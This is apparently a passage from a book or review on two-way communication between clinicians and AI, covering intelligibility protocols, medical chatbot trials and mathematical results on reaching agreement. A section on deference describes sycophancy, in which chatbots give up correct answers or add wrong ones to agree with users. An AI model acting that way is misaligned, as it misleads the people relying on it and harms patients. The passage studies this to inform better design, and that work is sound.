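A message helps only if the recipient can use it. Srinivasan and colleagues proposed judging this by what the recipient does next, using criteria they called intelligibility axioms. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) extended these to six. Under the first three, an AI's explanation is intelligible to a person if the person confirms it, refutes it, or performs better because of it. The other three apply the same criteria to what the person sends the AI. Two-way intelligibility means that messages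 are intelligible in both directions.

The axioms give sufficient but not necessary signs of understanding. Nobody can properly refute an argument without understanding it, so a proper refutation is evidence of understanding. But a doctor may understand an explanation and say nothing, or perform no better because she already knew what was in it. The same is true of machines. In experiments on drug design, adding chemists' knowledge improved one type of neural network on 71 of 73 datasets and another type on 63. The axioms imply that the networks could use the knowledge in those cases, but imply nothing about the rest, where a network may already have had the same information in another form.

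The axioms are less reliable than they seem, even as sufficient signs of intelligibility. People who over-rely on an AI confirm explanations they have hardly read. Improved performance can also mislead. The invented feature weights in Li and Yin's experiment made people more accurate, so the axioms would count the weights as intelligible, even though they contained no information about how the AI had reached its predictions.

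### The predict-and-explain protocol

Baskar and colleagues built a protocol called PXP around these ideas. One party opens a session by sending a prediction about a case and an explanation for that prediction. The other party compares them with its own, then replies with one of four tags and its current prediction and explanation.

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions match | Ratify | Revise or refute |
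| Predictions differ | Revise or refute | Reject |

When only the predictions or only the explanations agree, the recipient first tries to learn from the message. If its new prediction and new explanation both match the sender's, it tags its reply "revise"; otherwise, it uses "refute". Either party can end the session. A bounded version of the protocol limits how often a tag can repeat, so that the parties cannot refute each other forever. The protocol works properly only if both parties apply the same standard when deciding whether two predictions or explanations agree.

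The tags then define intelligibility:

- A session is one-way intelligible for a party that sends at least one "ratify" or "revise" and never sends "reject".
- It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both parties.
- An AI is strongly intelligible to a person if every session between them is one-way intelligible for that person. It is ultra-strongly intelligible if the person also revises at least once, which suggests that the AI has taught them something.

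The doctor and her AI could have a short session of this kind. Suppose their predictions match if they recommend the same action, and their explanations agree if they list the same findings. The AI opens with "do not treat", citing the lab result and the record pattern. The doctor agrees with the action but not with the explanation. She accepts the record pattern but insists on keeping the bedside sign, so she sends "refute" with all three findings. The AI adds the sign to its list. Its prediction and explanation now match hers, so it sends "revise". She sends "ratify" and ends the session.

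The session is two-way intelligible, and both parties now put the chance of disease at 67%. But the tags record only the AI's change of mind. The doctor's view also changed when she learned about the record pattern in a message tagged "refute". Since each changed the other's view, the session also meets the definition of full collaboration. It would have been only bi-directional if she had already known about the pattern.

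Disagreement causes a more serious problem for the definitions. A senior radiologist judged the Covid-19 system's explanations for 30 X-rays, described earlier, and found 17 sufficient and 13 incomplete or incorrect. Under Srinivasan and colleagues' original axioms, the 13 refutations implied that the radiologist understood those explanations, but nothing followed about the other 17. Under PXP, only the 17 count as one-way intelligible for the radiologist. Baskar and colleagues made this change because a "refute" tag alone does not show whether the sender understood the explanation and disagreed, or could not understand it.

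A doctor who disagrees with both the prediction and the explanation has to send "reject", even if she fully understood both and is right. Her session then counts as unintelligible. Baskar and colleagues do not apply this rule strictly. They tagged three cases "refute" rather than "reject", although the radiologist thought the diagnosis was wrong and the explanation incomplete.

### Experiments with a language model

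Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, tested PXP with the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model diagnosed 20 chest X-rays, each showing one of five conditions, and planned how to synthesise 20 small drug molecules. For the X-rays, a database of expert diagnoses and reports stood in for the human, and another language model judged whether two explanations agreed. For the molecules, one of the researchers, a chemist, assessed the plans. Two chemists with different levels of training then repeated the task. Sessions could last up to ten messages.

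Nineteen of the 20 X-ray sessions were two-way intelligible, as were 17 to 19 of the 20 sessions in each round of the drug task. In the researcher's own round, the chemist and the AI agreed on eight molecules within three exchanges, and on seven more after some refuting and revising. The AI could evidently respond to corrections in ordinary language.

However, the scoring made high totals likely. In this version of the protocol, the AI's reply counted as "revise" if its answer had changed, whether or not it now agreed with the human's. Neither party could send "reject" until late in a session. Mestha and colleagues also looked for sessions in which the human side only ratified or revised, and revised at least once. They found none, so the experiment provides little evidence that the AI taught the chemists anything. The X-ray database could not have revised its answers in any case.

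The effect on accuracy depended on whether the AI's revisions were checked. With the X-rays, the AI could keep a revision only if it improved accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its accuracy on test cases rose as sessions got longer. The two chemists worked without this check, so the AI could accept their feedback, and count as having understood it, without performing any better. Each round had only 20 cases. The experiment also did not compare PXP with an ordinary conversation, so it doesn't show whether the tags themselves help.

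### Correcting the AI's reasons

PEIRS, a program from the early 1990s that helped pathologists interpret blood chemistry reports, was built up over months through a user's corrections. It worked from an ordered set of rules and explained each interpretation by listing the rules it had used. If the pathologist disagreed, she supplied a correction, and the program added or changed a rule. Baskar and colleagues report that PEIRS started with about 200 rules and had 950 after roughly 120 working days, all from the corrections of one pathologist who had no programming experience. It interpreted about 500 reports a day, and about 92% of its interpretations were right for the right reasons. A later system of the same kind was still handling about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

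The pathologist could correct PEIRS because it was an interpretable model, which let her find the faulty rule. The trade-off was that PEIRS could not form rules of its own, so it could help her stay consistent when she was tired but not suggest anything she did not already know.

Explanatory interactive learning extends the idea to neural networks, which have no rules to edit. The network shows its prediction and an explanation, the user corrects the explanation, and the system turns the correction into extra training data. For example, Rudin describes a network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays. A radiologist could mark the word as irrelevant. The system would then make copies of the image with the word removed or replaced, label them all with the same diagnosis, and train the network on them until the word no longer affected the prediction. Some versions for images explain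 predictions using concepts that a person can recognise, which makes the explanations easier to correct.

A user who corrects the AI's reasons can find faults that they would miss by correcting only its conclusions. If the network gives the right diagnosis because of the word "portable", a user who checks only diagnoses will see no error. However, the correction mostly helps later patients, as do the overrides that a hospital stores for retraining.

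These methods also assume that the user is right. PEIRS has to change its rules to fit every correction. Baskar and colleagues note that in explanatory interactive learning, the machine never refutes the person, and nobody expects the person to revise. Trusting every correction may be reasonable when they all come from a senior pathologist, but it is much riskier when they come from the general public. *Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loop with some supervision, in which the AI explains, takes feedback and updates, while the system keeps a log and passes disputes to someone with the authority to settle them. It is a position paper without experiments, so the benefits are untested.

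### Members of the public with medical chatbots

The most informative test of people giving information back to an AI is a randomised study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. They gave 1,298 UK adults descriptions of medical problems, such as a student's sudden severe headache, and asked them to imagine having the problem at home. Participants chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered. Some had to consult a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while the others could use whatever they normally would, mostly a web search.

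Given the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing the right action and worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

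The transcripts show roughly where the information went missing.

| A relevant condition appeared in | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's answer to the full description | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant's final answer | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |

Accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's answer. Participants often left out important facts. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Participants later added to it in only seven of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model was likely to suggest.

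More information was lost on the way back from the AI to the person. On average, the models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The models were also inconsistent. When two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

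The study shows that being able to converse with a good model is not enough to ensure good decisions. It does not show that two-way exchange is worse than one-way advice, because no group received a model's answer to the full description. The participants were acting out a scenario, and may have been less careful than people with real symptoms. The data come from August to October 2024, and current models are much stronger. They may ask better questions and give more consistent advice, but users still have to give them the facts and recognise a good answer.

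Tests without real people predict these problems poorly. When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with language models playing patients, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

People with medical training seem to lose much less. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial of 68 students, in which those with a language model gave the correct leading diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. The students may have known which findings to report, or found it easier to recognise a correct suggestion. The trial is small and covers one specialty, but it suggests that the value of exchanging information with the AI depends heavily on the user.

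### Getting the AI to ask

Patients do not have to know which facts matter when they see a doctor, because the doctor asks. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between what a patient first says and the tidy case descriptions in most tests of medical AI. It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the one they finally accepted in 66 cases.

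An AI could choose its questions by how much it expects the answers to reduce its uncertainty. For a chance p of disease, uncertainty in bits is

U(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and the expected gain from a question is the present uncertainty minus the average uncertainty after the answer. At 50%, the doctor's AI has the maximum of 1 bit. If it asks about the bedside sign, there is a 30% chance that the answer is yes, which would take it to 67%, and a 70% chance that the answer is no, which would take it to 43%. The expected gain is only 0.035 bits. Asking about a finding that occurs in 90% of the sick and 10% of the healthy would gain 0.53 bits, and a yes would raise the chance of disease to 90%, above the doctor's threshold for treatment. The AI should ask about that finding first.

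*MedClarify* (2026) describes an AI agent that lists possible diagnoses, then asks the questions that should best distinguish them. Leaving key facts out of a case raised the error rates of leading language models by up to 10 to 15 percentage points, and asking questions substantially improved the agent's accuracy.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) reports that simply telling models to ask questions made their diagnoses worse on MediQ, a 2024 benchmark. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (2026) cites a more recent finding that models that reason well do not necessarily gather information well. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) suggests that this is because training teaches models to continue the text they are given, which gives them little practice at noticing what is missing. That is plausible, but the success of MedClarify suggests that a suitable procedure can at least partly compensate.

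People seem to like it when an AI asks them for more context. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), 130 participants preferred a health chatbot that did this over the model it was based on, and rated it as more helpful and efficient. These ratings do not show whether its answers were more accurate.

Each question also costs the user time and effort. Dong, Jhunjhunwala and Kanoria (2026), in *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search*, study this mathematically for an AI that recommends products. A shopper can describe her preferences in detail or choose from a longer list. What she gains overall is

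value of the chosen product − c × information she sends − s × log(number of options)

where c and s are the costs of communicating and of searching. If the AI draws its suggestions directly from its beliefs about her preferences, the best policy may combine some description with several options, or skip the description altogether. If it can adjust how closely its suggestions follow her description, and there are many product features to consider, it is best to rely entirely on whichever of the two is cheaper. Saying more is therefore not always better, even to an AI that interprets every message perfectly. The result applies less directly to a patient, who may not recognise the right diagnosis on a list as easily as a shopper recognises the right headphones.

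### When the AI gives way to the user

When users can correct an AI, they can also change its right answers to wrong ones. Suppose an AI answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, and a user objects to 6 of its 10 wrong answers and 9 of its 90 right ones. If the AI changes its answer whenever she objects, it ends up with 87 right answers, 3 fewer than it started with. An AI that started with only 60 right answers would improve to 78 with a user who objected at the same rates. Deferring to users is therefore more likely to do harm as AI systems become more accurate.

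The stronger AI could still benefit from the objections if it evaluated each one. If it accepted five of the six sound objections and only two of the nine mistaken ones, it would reach 93.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with its user. Developers tune language models towards answers that people prefer, which may encourage sycophancy. Mestha and colleagues' experiment shows that an AI can agree with people without becoming more accurate, since theirs could incorporate the chemists' feedback without performing any better. In two of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the chatbot began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the user supplied more details. Neither study deliberately gave a model false corrections, so they do not show how often models abandon a correct answer under pressure from users.

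Asking the user for evidence is one possible defence. If the doctor tells the AI "it isn't that disease", the AI can ask what she has seen and change its estimate only as far as her answer justifies. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* describes diagnostic systems that keep considering several explanations and challenge the one that looks most plausible at first. Such a system should be less likely to settle on whatever the user suggests.

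### When the user gives way to the AI

Contributing to an answer can also make people less critical of it. In the bird experiment by Gomez and colleagues, 28 people who knew little about birds judged an AI's identifications. Sometimes they only requested an answer. At other times they first described the bird's features, with or without the AI suggesting which ones to describe. The descriptions did not affect the AI's answers, which were fixed in advance and correct for 15 of the 24 birds.

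Participants agreed with the AI in 34% of cases when they had only requested its answer, and in about half when they had described the bird. They became more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. When the AI had suggested which features to describe, the odds that they would accept a wrong answer roughly doubled. They also spent about two seconds less considering each answer. The system did not use the descriptions, so the appearance of being consulted was enough to increase participants' trust. Some of this extra trust might have been warranted if the system had used them.

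Being able to question an AI does not necessarily make people more critical either. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He and Aishwarya, 2025) compared a dashboard of explanations with an interface that let users ask for them in conversation. Users of the conversational interface understood the AI better and trusted it more, but both groups clearly over-relied on it. Over-reliance was even greater when a language model made the conversation more fluent. He and Aishwarya suspect an illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand something better than they do. A fluent chatbot may strengthen that illusion because it answers every question they ask.

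## Full collaboration and the mathematics of reaching agreement

Full collaboration extends two-way exchange by having the doctor, as well as the AI, revise their answer, and the two decide what to do through their exchange. Each can then catch the other's mistakes, including mistakes in the corrections.

Two parties can easily reach a single answer if one gives way, as a sycophantic chatbot or an over-trusting user will. If both change their minds only for good reasons, it is harder to know whether they will agree and how good their answer will be. Mathematicians and economists have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly without AI in mind.

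### Agreeing to disagree

Robert Aumann, a game theorist, proved the central theorem in 1976. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, restates it for two people who start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world (a common prior), learn different things, and update correctly. If each knows the other's current estimate, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end, then the two estimates must be equal. They cannot "agree to disagree", even if neither knows anything about the other's evidence.

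They can reach this point by taking turns announcing their estimates, each updating on the other's last one. The doctor and the AI need only three messages to pool their evidence this way, without describing any of it. Both know the lab result, which puts the chance of disease at 40%. The AI announces 50%. It would have announced 25% if the record pattern had been absent, so the doctor infers that the pattern is present and announces 67%. She would have announced 43% without the bedside sign, so the AI infers that the sign is present and announces 67% too.

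This works because the doctor knows what the AI might have found and which number each finding would produce. Earlier, she could not tell from "50%" alone whether the AI had used the lab result. Aumann's theorem covers such doubts by treating them as further unknowns, with probabilities assigned by the common prior. An ideal reasoner would weigh every possibility, but a real doctor could hardly list them.

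The theorem's assumptions also imply that each party should expect the other's next estimate to equal, on average, the one it has just announced. After the AI announces 50%, there is a 30% chance that the doctor will answer 67% and a 70% chance that she will answer 43%, which averages to about 50%. In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice tells him that she puts it at 90%. She should expect his new estimate to average 90%. People rarely enter an argument with that expectation, and Aaronson lists some familiar reasons, such as discarding unwelcome evidence, understanding the question differently, and arguing for sport.

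### How long the conversation takes

Aaronson first suspected that honest people fail to agree because the conversation would take too long, but then proved that it need not. Let ε be the gap that the two parties will tolerate between their estimates, and δ the probability of a larger gap that they will accept. Then they need at most

1/(δε²)

messages, however much each of them knows. With both set at 0.1, that is 1,000 messages.

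The proof tracks the average square of the current estimate over all the cases the prior allows. New information tends to push estimates towards 0 or 1, which raises this average. As long as the parties' estimates have at least a δ chance of differing by more than ε, each message raises the average by more than δε². The average can't exceed 1, so that chance must eventually fall below δ.

Aaronson also constructed cases in which repeatedly announcing one's latest estimate takes nearly 1/ε² messages to reach agreement, although a different way of communicating needs only two.

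Computation is a bigger obstacle than communication. An ideal reasoner must track a probability for every possible state of the world, and 10,000 yes-or-no facts allow 2^10,000 states. Aaronson found a procedure that imitates such reasoners. Its running time does not depend on the number of facts, but it grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶). At the values of δ and ε above, that expression is a billion, which makes the procedure useless in practice.

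### A protocol without ideal reasoners

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, replace ideal reasoning with a form of calibration that an ordinary program can achieve. Their protocol works as follows:

1. A case arrives. The AI and the person each see their own information about it, which may overlap.
2. The AI sends a prediction between 0 and 1.
3. The person replies with her own prediction.
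4. If the two predictions are less than ε apart, the conversation ends. Otherwise, the AI sends a new prediction, the person replies, and so on.
5. Both learn the true outcome and can use it in later cases.

The parties exchange no explanations, so the protocol does not depend on two-way intelligibility. In a second version, they exchange preferred actions instead of numbers. The AI might recommend "do not treat" and the doctor might answer "treat". They agree once, according to each party's own prediction, the other's action is at most ε worse than the best one available.

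The condition on both parties is conversation calibration. Suppose that the doctor's last prediction was 40% and the AI answers 60%. Across all the cases in which this happens in a given round, 60% of the patients should turn out to be sick. Let p be the AI's prediction in round k, q the doctor's prediction in the round before, and y the outcome, which is 1 for a sick patient and 0 for a healthy one. The AI is conversation-calibrated if, for every round k in which it speaks and every pair of values v and w,

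sum of [p = v] × [q = w] × (p − y) = 0

where the sum runs over all cases that reach round k, and each square bracket again equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The doctor's condition is the same with the roles swapped. The formal version allows small errors and groups the other party's predictions into ranges.

An ideal reasoner with a correct prior would satisfy this condition automatically, but the condition is much weaker than ideal reasoning. Neither party needs a prior, and the predictions only have to be right on average given the last two numbers, without taking into account anything said earlier in the conversation.

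Conversation calibration forces agreement because every persistent disagreement makes the predictions more accurate. If the doctor gives 100 patients a 40% chance of being sick and the AI answers 60%, calibration means that 60 of them are sick. The doctor's predictions then have an average squared error of 0.28 and the AI's have 0.24. The difference of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 gap between their predictions. In general, a round that leaves the parties more than ε apart on at least a share δ of all cases reduces the average squared error by at least δε². The error cannot fall below zero, so the parties cannot keep disagreeing on that many cases.

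### What the guarantees amount to

The table shows the guarantees with ε and δ both set at 0.1.

| | Exchanging predictions | Exchanging actions |
|---|---|---|
| Most rounds needed, informal statement | 1/(ε²δ) = 1,000 | 1/(εδ) = 100 |
| Most rounds needed, formal result | 2/(ε²δ) = 2,000 | 1/(εδ) + 1 = 101 |
| Average gain from each round | Squared error falls by about 0.001 | Utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by about 0.01 |
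| Cases needed first | Of the order of 1/(ε⁶δ³), or a billion | Of the order of 1/(ε²δ²), or 10,000, times factors for the number of actions and outcomes |

These limits apply to 90% of cases, and the rest may take longer. The limit for predictions grows in proportion to the number of outcomes the parties predict at once, so in the informal version it is 5,000 rounds for the chances of five diseases. The limit for actions stays at 100 rounds however many outcomes there are.

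Exchanging 1,000 predictions about one patient would be impractical, but agreement should rarely take that many. The 1,000-round limit allows for an initial squared error of 1, which would mean being certain and wrong every time. Calibrated predictions of a yes-or-no outcome can never have an average squared error above 0.25, so the same argument gives a limit of about 250 rounds. The limit is lower still when sharing information can improve the predictions only slightly. Among patients with the lab result in the running example, the AI's predictions have an average squared error of 0.225, and perfect pooling would reduce it only to 0.215. Since each round reduces the error by at least 0.001, the conversation could not last much more than ten rounds.

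The billion cases are a more serious limitation, since no doctor will see that many. The figure is for the worst case, because Collina and colleagues make no assumption about how cases arise. Their guarantee would hold even if the mix of patients kept changing in the least favorable way.

The accuracy guarantee is also limited. The final predictions are on average at least as accurate as the AI's first prediction and the doctor's first reply, but the doctor gives that reply after seeing the AI's prediction. If seeing that prediction made her less accurate, the theorem does not show that the final predictions are better than the ones she would have made alone, so it does not quite guarantee complementarity.

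### Turning a black box into a conversation partner

Collina and colleagues show how to convert any model into one that meets the condition, regardless of who it interacts with. The conversion uses only the model's outputs, so a hospital could apply it to a commercial risk score without knowing the formula.

The black box makes only the first prediction. A simple program makes the later ones, without going back to the scan or the blood test. It keeps a separate record of past outcomes for each round and each range of replies from the doctor. When she replies "60%", the program looks up the outcomes of patients at that point in earlier conversations and chooses its next prediction to keep that record calibrated.

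This kind of collaboration is rather limited. The AI contributes its knowledge of this patient only once, through its first number, and its later revisions mostly correct the doctor's numbers based on past results. The arrangement still passes the influence test, because the doctor's reply changes the AI's output, and it can pass the revision test. A black box can therefore take part in full collaboration, at least in a form where the two sides exchange only numbers.

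### Do people meet the condition?

The conversion makes the AI conversation-calibrated, but the doctor must be too for the two to be guaranteed to converge. If she is not, the AI's replies are still on average at least as accurate as the numbers she has just given, but her next reply can undo any improvement.

Earlier experiments give reason to doubt that people meet conversation calibration, which requires a prediction to be right on average given the number the AI has just shown. The fact-checkers studied by Agarwal and colleagues were overconfident, and the radiologists often moved in the wrong direction after seeing the AI's number. The radiologists' error matters more here because it was a response to that number.

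Neither group had thousands of cases to learn from, and people might improve with practice, but they would need a lot of it. If each party's predictions fall into ten ranges, there are 100 possible pairs of predictions in every round. A doctor who saw 50 patients for each pair would need 5,000 patients for a single round, and the frequencies she observed could still be off by about 14 percentage points by chance. She would also have to learn how each patient turned out, which is not always possible. Exchanging actions is more manageable, because "treat" and "do not treat" form only four pairs.

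Software could apply the same conversion to the doctor that it applies to the model. The guarantee would then hold, but the software would generate all of the doctor's answers after her first number.

### Two coins

Even two perfectly calibrated parties can agree on a poor answer. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) illustrates this with two fair coins. Suppose that the doctor sees one coin, the AI sees the other, and they have to predict whether the coins match. One coin alone gives no information about whether they match, so both predict 50%. They agree at once and have no reason to continue, although either would know the answer if the other said "mine is heads".

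Matching problems in medicine have a similar structure. Neither a donor's tissue type nor a patient's reveals much on its own about whether the organ will suit the patient. Two parties who each knew only one of the two tissue types could exchange probabilities repeatedly without learning much.

A common way to avoid this is to exchange evidence. In Tariq and colleagues' "collaborative exploration", the analyst and the AI examine network logs and threat reports together instead of comparing verdicts. When language models played both roles, they detected up to 85.7% of intrusions that were of a kind new to the classifier.

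Agreement on an action can hide even more information than agreement on a number. In the earlier rare-disease example, one flag raises the chance of disease to 6.5% and two raise it to 83.1%. Suppose the doctor and the AI have both flagged a patient, and treatment is worthwhile only if the chance of disease is above 80%. If they exchange only recommended actions, each recommends no treatment based on its own flag, so they agree and the patient goes untreated. If the AI had sent its estimate of 6.5% instead, the doctor would have realised that the AI had also flagged the patient, and would have raised their own estimate to 83.1%.

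In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) prove that such losses can be large. They measure a problem's difficulty by the number of bits the best possible conversation would need, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. For a problem that needs ten bits, two parties can agree on an action immediately and achieve a utility of only 1/32, out of a maximum of 1. If they keep talking until the agreed action would never change again, they are assured a utility of only 1/32, and getting there can take more messages than describing everything they have seen.

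### When agreement does pool knowledge

The coins cause trouble because each is worthless without the other. Frongillo and colleagues call such evidence complementary, and show that agreement is safe in the opposite case, when the parties' evidence consists of substitutes. With v(A) again as the value of the AI's signal alone and v(A|H) as its value to the doctor, the signals are substitutes if

v(A|H) ≤ v(A)

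so that each piece of evidence is worth less to someone who has the other. The inequality must also hold at every stage, given whatever the conversation has revealed so far. Under that condition, two ideal reasoners who nearly agree must both be close to the estimate they would reach by sharing everything.

Measured by squared error, v(A) is 0 and v(A|H) is 0.25 for the coins, so the condition fails completely. The bedside sign and the record pattern satisfy it. Among patients with the lab result, the pattern reduces the squared error by 0.0150 for someone who does not know about the sign and by 0.0137 for the doctor, who does.

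The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the rare-disease example, the AI's flag is about eight times as valuable when combined with the doctor's flag as it is alone, so the two flags are complements. Exchanging probabilities still reveals both flags, because each party's number depends on whether it has a flag. The exchange fails in the coin example because a party announces "50%" whether it sees heads or tails.

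*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) weakens the requirement and no longer assumes ideal reasoners. Its condition, called weak learning, compares three sets of models: those that use only the doctor's information, only the AI's, or both. Whenever some model that uses both does better than a constant guess, some model that uses only one party's information must also do at least slightly better. A small advantage is enough because the conversation can build on it round by round.

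Linear models, which add up the available facts with fixed weights, satisfy this condition, so the parties' final predictions are on average about as accurate as the best linear model that uses all of their information, even though neither party sees the other's information. This holds for ideal reasoners with any common prior.

This guarantee holds for the coins but is not useful there. Whether two coins match depends on the combination, and no weighted sum of the two predicts a match better than always answering 50%. The guarantee is more useful when each party's evidence is informative by itself, as most symptoms and test results are.

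The stronger guarantee also requires more of the parties. Each party's prediction must now be as accurate as any model in its own set could make it, given the last two numbers exchanged. After the first round, the AI can no longer rely on a record of past outcomes and must keep using what it knows about the case. The doctor must also keep using what she has seen, which is harder than being right on average.

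### Why one exchange may not be enough

Collina and colleagues prove that using a formula to combine the parties' first predictions, instead of having the parties converse, can fail even when the best predictions are all linear.

In an invented example, a patient's hospital stay consists of days for surgery and days for recovery. The AI has reliable information that surgery will take 4 days but only a rough estimate of 3 for recovery, so it predicts 7. The doctor knows that recovery will take 6 days and assumes the usual 2 for surgery, so she predicts 8. The right answer is 10, but no formula can produce it from 7 and 8 alone, because the AI's 7 could equally have been 2 days of surgery and 5 of recovery, which would make the right answer 8. If the AI receives the doctor's prediction and has the information that she assumes 2 days for surgery, it can subtract 2 from 8 to get her 6 days for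 recovery, add its own 4 for surgery, and answer 10.

In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove the more general limit on formulas mentioned earlier. They consider fixed rules that turn the parties' calibrated probabilities into a yes or a no, and call a rule reliable if it is never less accurate than the least accurate party, whatever the setting. They prove that every reliable rule must essentially always follow the same party, so any rule that really combines the two will be less accurate than both in some settings.

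Suppose that a doctor and an AI assess 120 patients, with these results:

| AI's estimate | Doctor's estimate | Patients | Sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90 | 90 |
| 90% | 40% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 90% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 40% | 10 | 8 |

The AI and the doctor are both calibrated. The AI gives 100 patients a 90% chance of being sick, and 90 of them are. It gives another 20 patients a 40% chance, and 8 of them are sick. The same numbers hold for the doctor. If each calls a patient sick when the estimate is above 50%, each is right about 102 of the 120 patients, or 85%. Averaging their estimates gets only 92 right, or 77%. Following whichever is more confident does equally badly, because both rules call all 20 disputed patients sick.

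Someone who had seen this table could do much better by calling patients sick when the two estimates match and healthy when they differ, which would be right for 118 of the 120. But the same rule would fail wherever the estimates were related differently. Calibration describes how each party's estimates relate to the outcome, but choosing a good rule also requires knowing how the two parties' estimates relate to each other.

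Peng and colleagues identify two ways around the problem. The first relies on independent errors. If many people are each right more often than not, and their errors are unrelated, a majority vote is more accurate than any one of them. A doctor and an AI who have read the same blood test cannot assume that their errors are unrelated. The second is to learn from past cases in which both parties' predictions and the outcome are known, as systems that learn to defer do.

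The theorem also leaves one exception. It is always safe to follow a calibrated party that is completely certain, because further evidence cannot change a true 0% or 100%. A hospital could therefore let one party decide and ask the other to step in only for obvious errors. A prediction of 95% is not enough, because it may be wrong in the same cases where the parties disagree.

Collina and colleagues point out that the theorem covers only fixed predictions, so it does not apply to their protocol, in which the parties interact. The table suggests that interaction helps here because the parties also learn from outcomes. If they only repeated the numbers in the table, they would gain nothing by talking. A conversation-calibrated doctor could not keep answering 40% after the AI had given 90%. None of those ten patients is sick, so she would learn to answer 0%.

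### Choosing what to say

Bedaywi and colleagues propose designing the conversation in advance instead of having the parties repeat their predictions. They sort each party's possible observations into a limited number of groups, and each party then announces only which groups its observation belongs to. For the coins, the groups would be heads and tails, which would solve the problem.

Their method finds suitable groups in a reasonable time whenever some short and useful conversation exists, even if nobody knows what it is. This requirement is weaker than substitutes or weak learning. The designed conversation can be longer than the best one by an amount that grows exponentially with the best one's length. Bedaywi and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method that has to find perfect conversations can avoid such growth in general. P = NP would mean that a large class of apparently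 intractable problems is easy.

The designer also needs a list of everything either party might observe, with the probability of each combination. A hospital could perhaps compile one for blood tests and diagnostic codes, but it would struggle to include a patient's mood, manner or smell, which Collina and colleagues give as examples of what a doctor notices and a model cannot easily use. The doctor would have to describe these in words. A language model can respond to the description, but these guarantees cover only numbers, actions and prearranged signals. Researchers therefore need trials of joint workflows to test whether people make better decisions by describing such observations to a model.

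## Experiments that compare ways of working together

To test whether people decide better when they can inform an AI, an experimenter would give everyone the same cases, AI and amount of time, and vary only whether the AI could use what the person told it. The closest published experiments keep the task fixed but also change something else, such as who decides, how long people spend, or how many people take part.

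### Varying one-way advice

Several experiments compare ways of working within the one-directional model. In *Five Degrees of Separation*, Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025) studied four diagnostic tasks: 14 radiologists looked for knee abnormalities on MRI scans, 44 medical professionals read ECGs, 16 orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays, and 256 specialists and trainees judged endoscopy videos. Some participants saw the AI's answer together with the case. Others answered first, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

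The tie-break mentioned earlier falls outside all three models. No doctor sees the AI's answer, and a second doctor settles any disagreement between the first doctor and the AI. Cabitza and colleagues simulated this arrangement by pairing doctors' unaided answers at random.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | AI's answer first | Doctor's answer first | Second doctor settles disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
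| MRI | 76% | 80% | 84% | 77% | 87% |
| ECG | 54% | 70% | 82% | 66% | 63% |
| X-ray | 79% | 78% | No data | 88% | 89% |
| Endoscopy | 77% | 82% | No data | 80% | 85% |

Doctors did better when they saw the AI's answer first, in both tasks where the researchers tried it. This is surprising because Buçinca and colleagues found that making people decide first reduced over-reliance. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the two ECG groups contained different people, and the two MRI arrangements covered different halves of the cases, which may not have been equally hard. The ECG readers were also much weaker than their AI, so anything that made them follow it more would have helped. But they can't simply have copied it, because they were right 82% of the time with an AI that was right 70% of the time.

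One-way advice achieved complementarity in every task except endoscopy, a better record than the average in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis would suggest.

The second doctor helped in three tasks and did harm in the fourth, and a formula explains why. If a doctor is right with probability H and the AI with probability A, and all the judgments are independent, then

accuracy = HA + (1 − H)AH + H(1 − A)H

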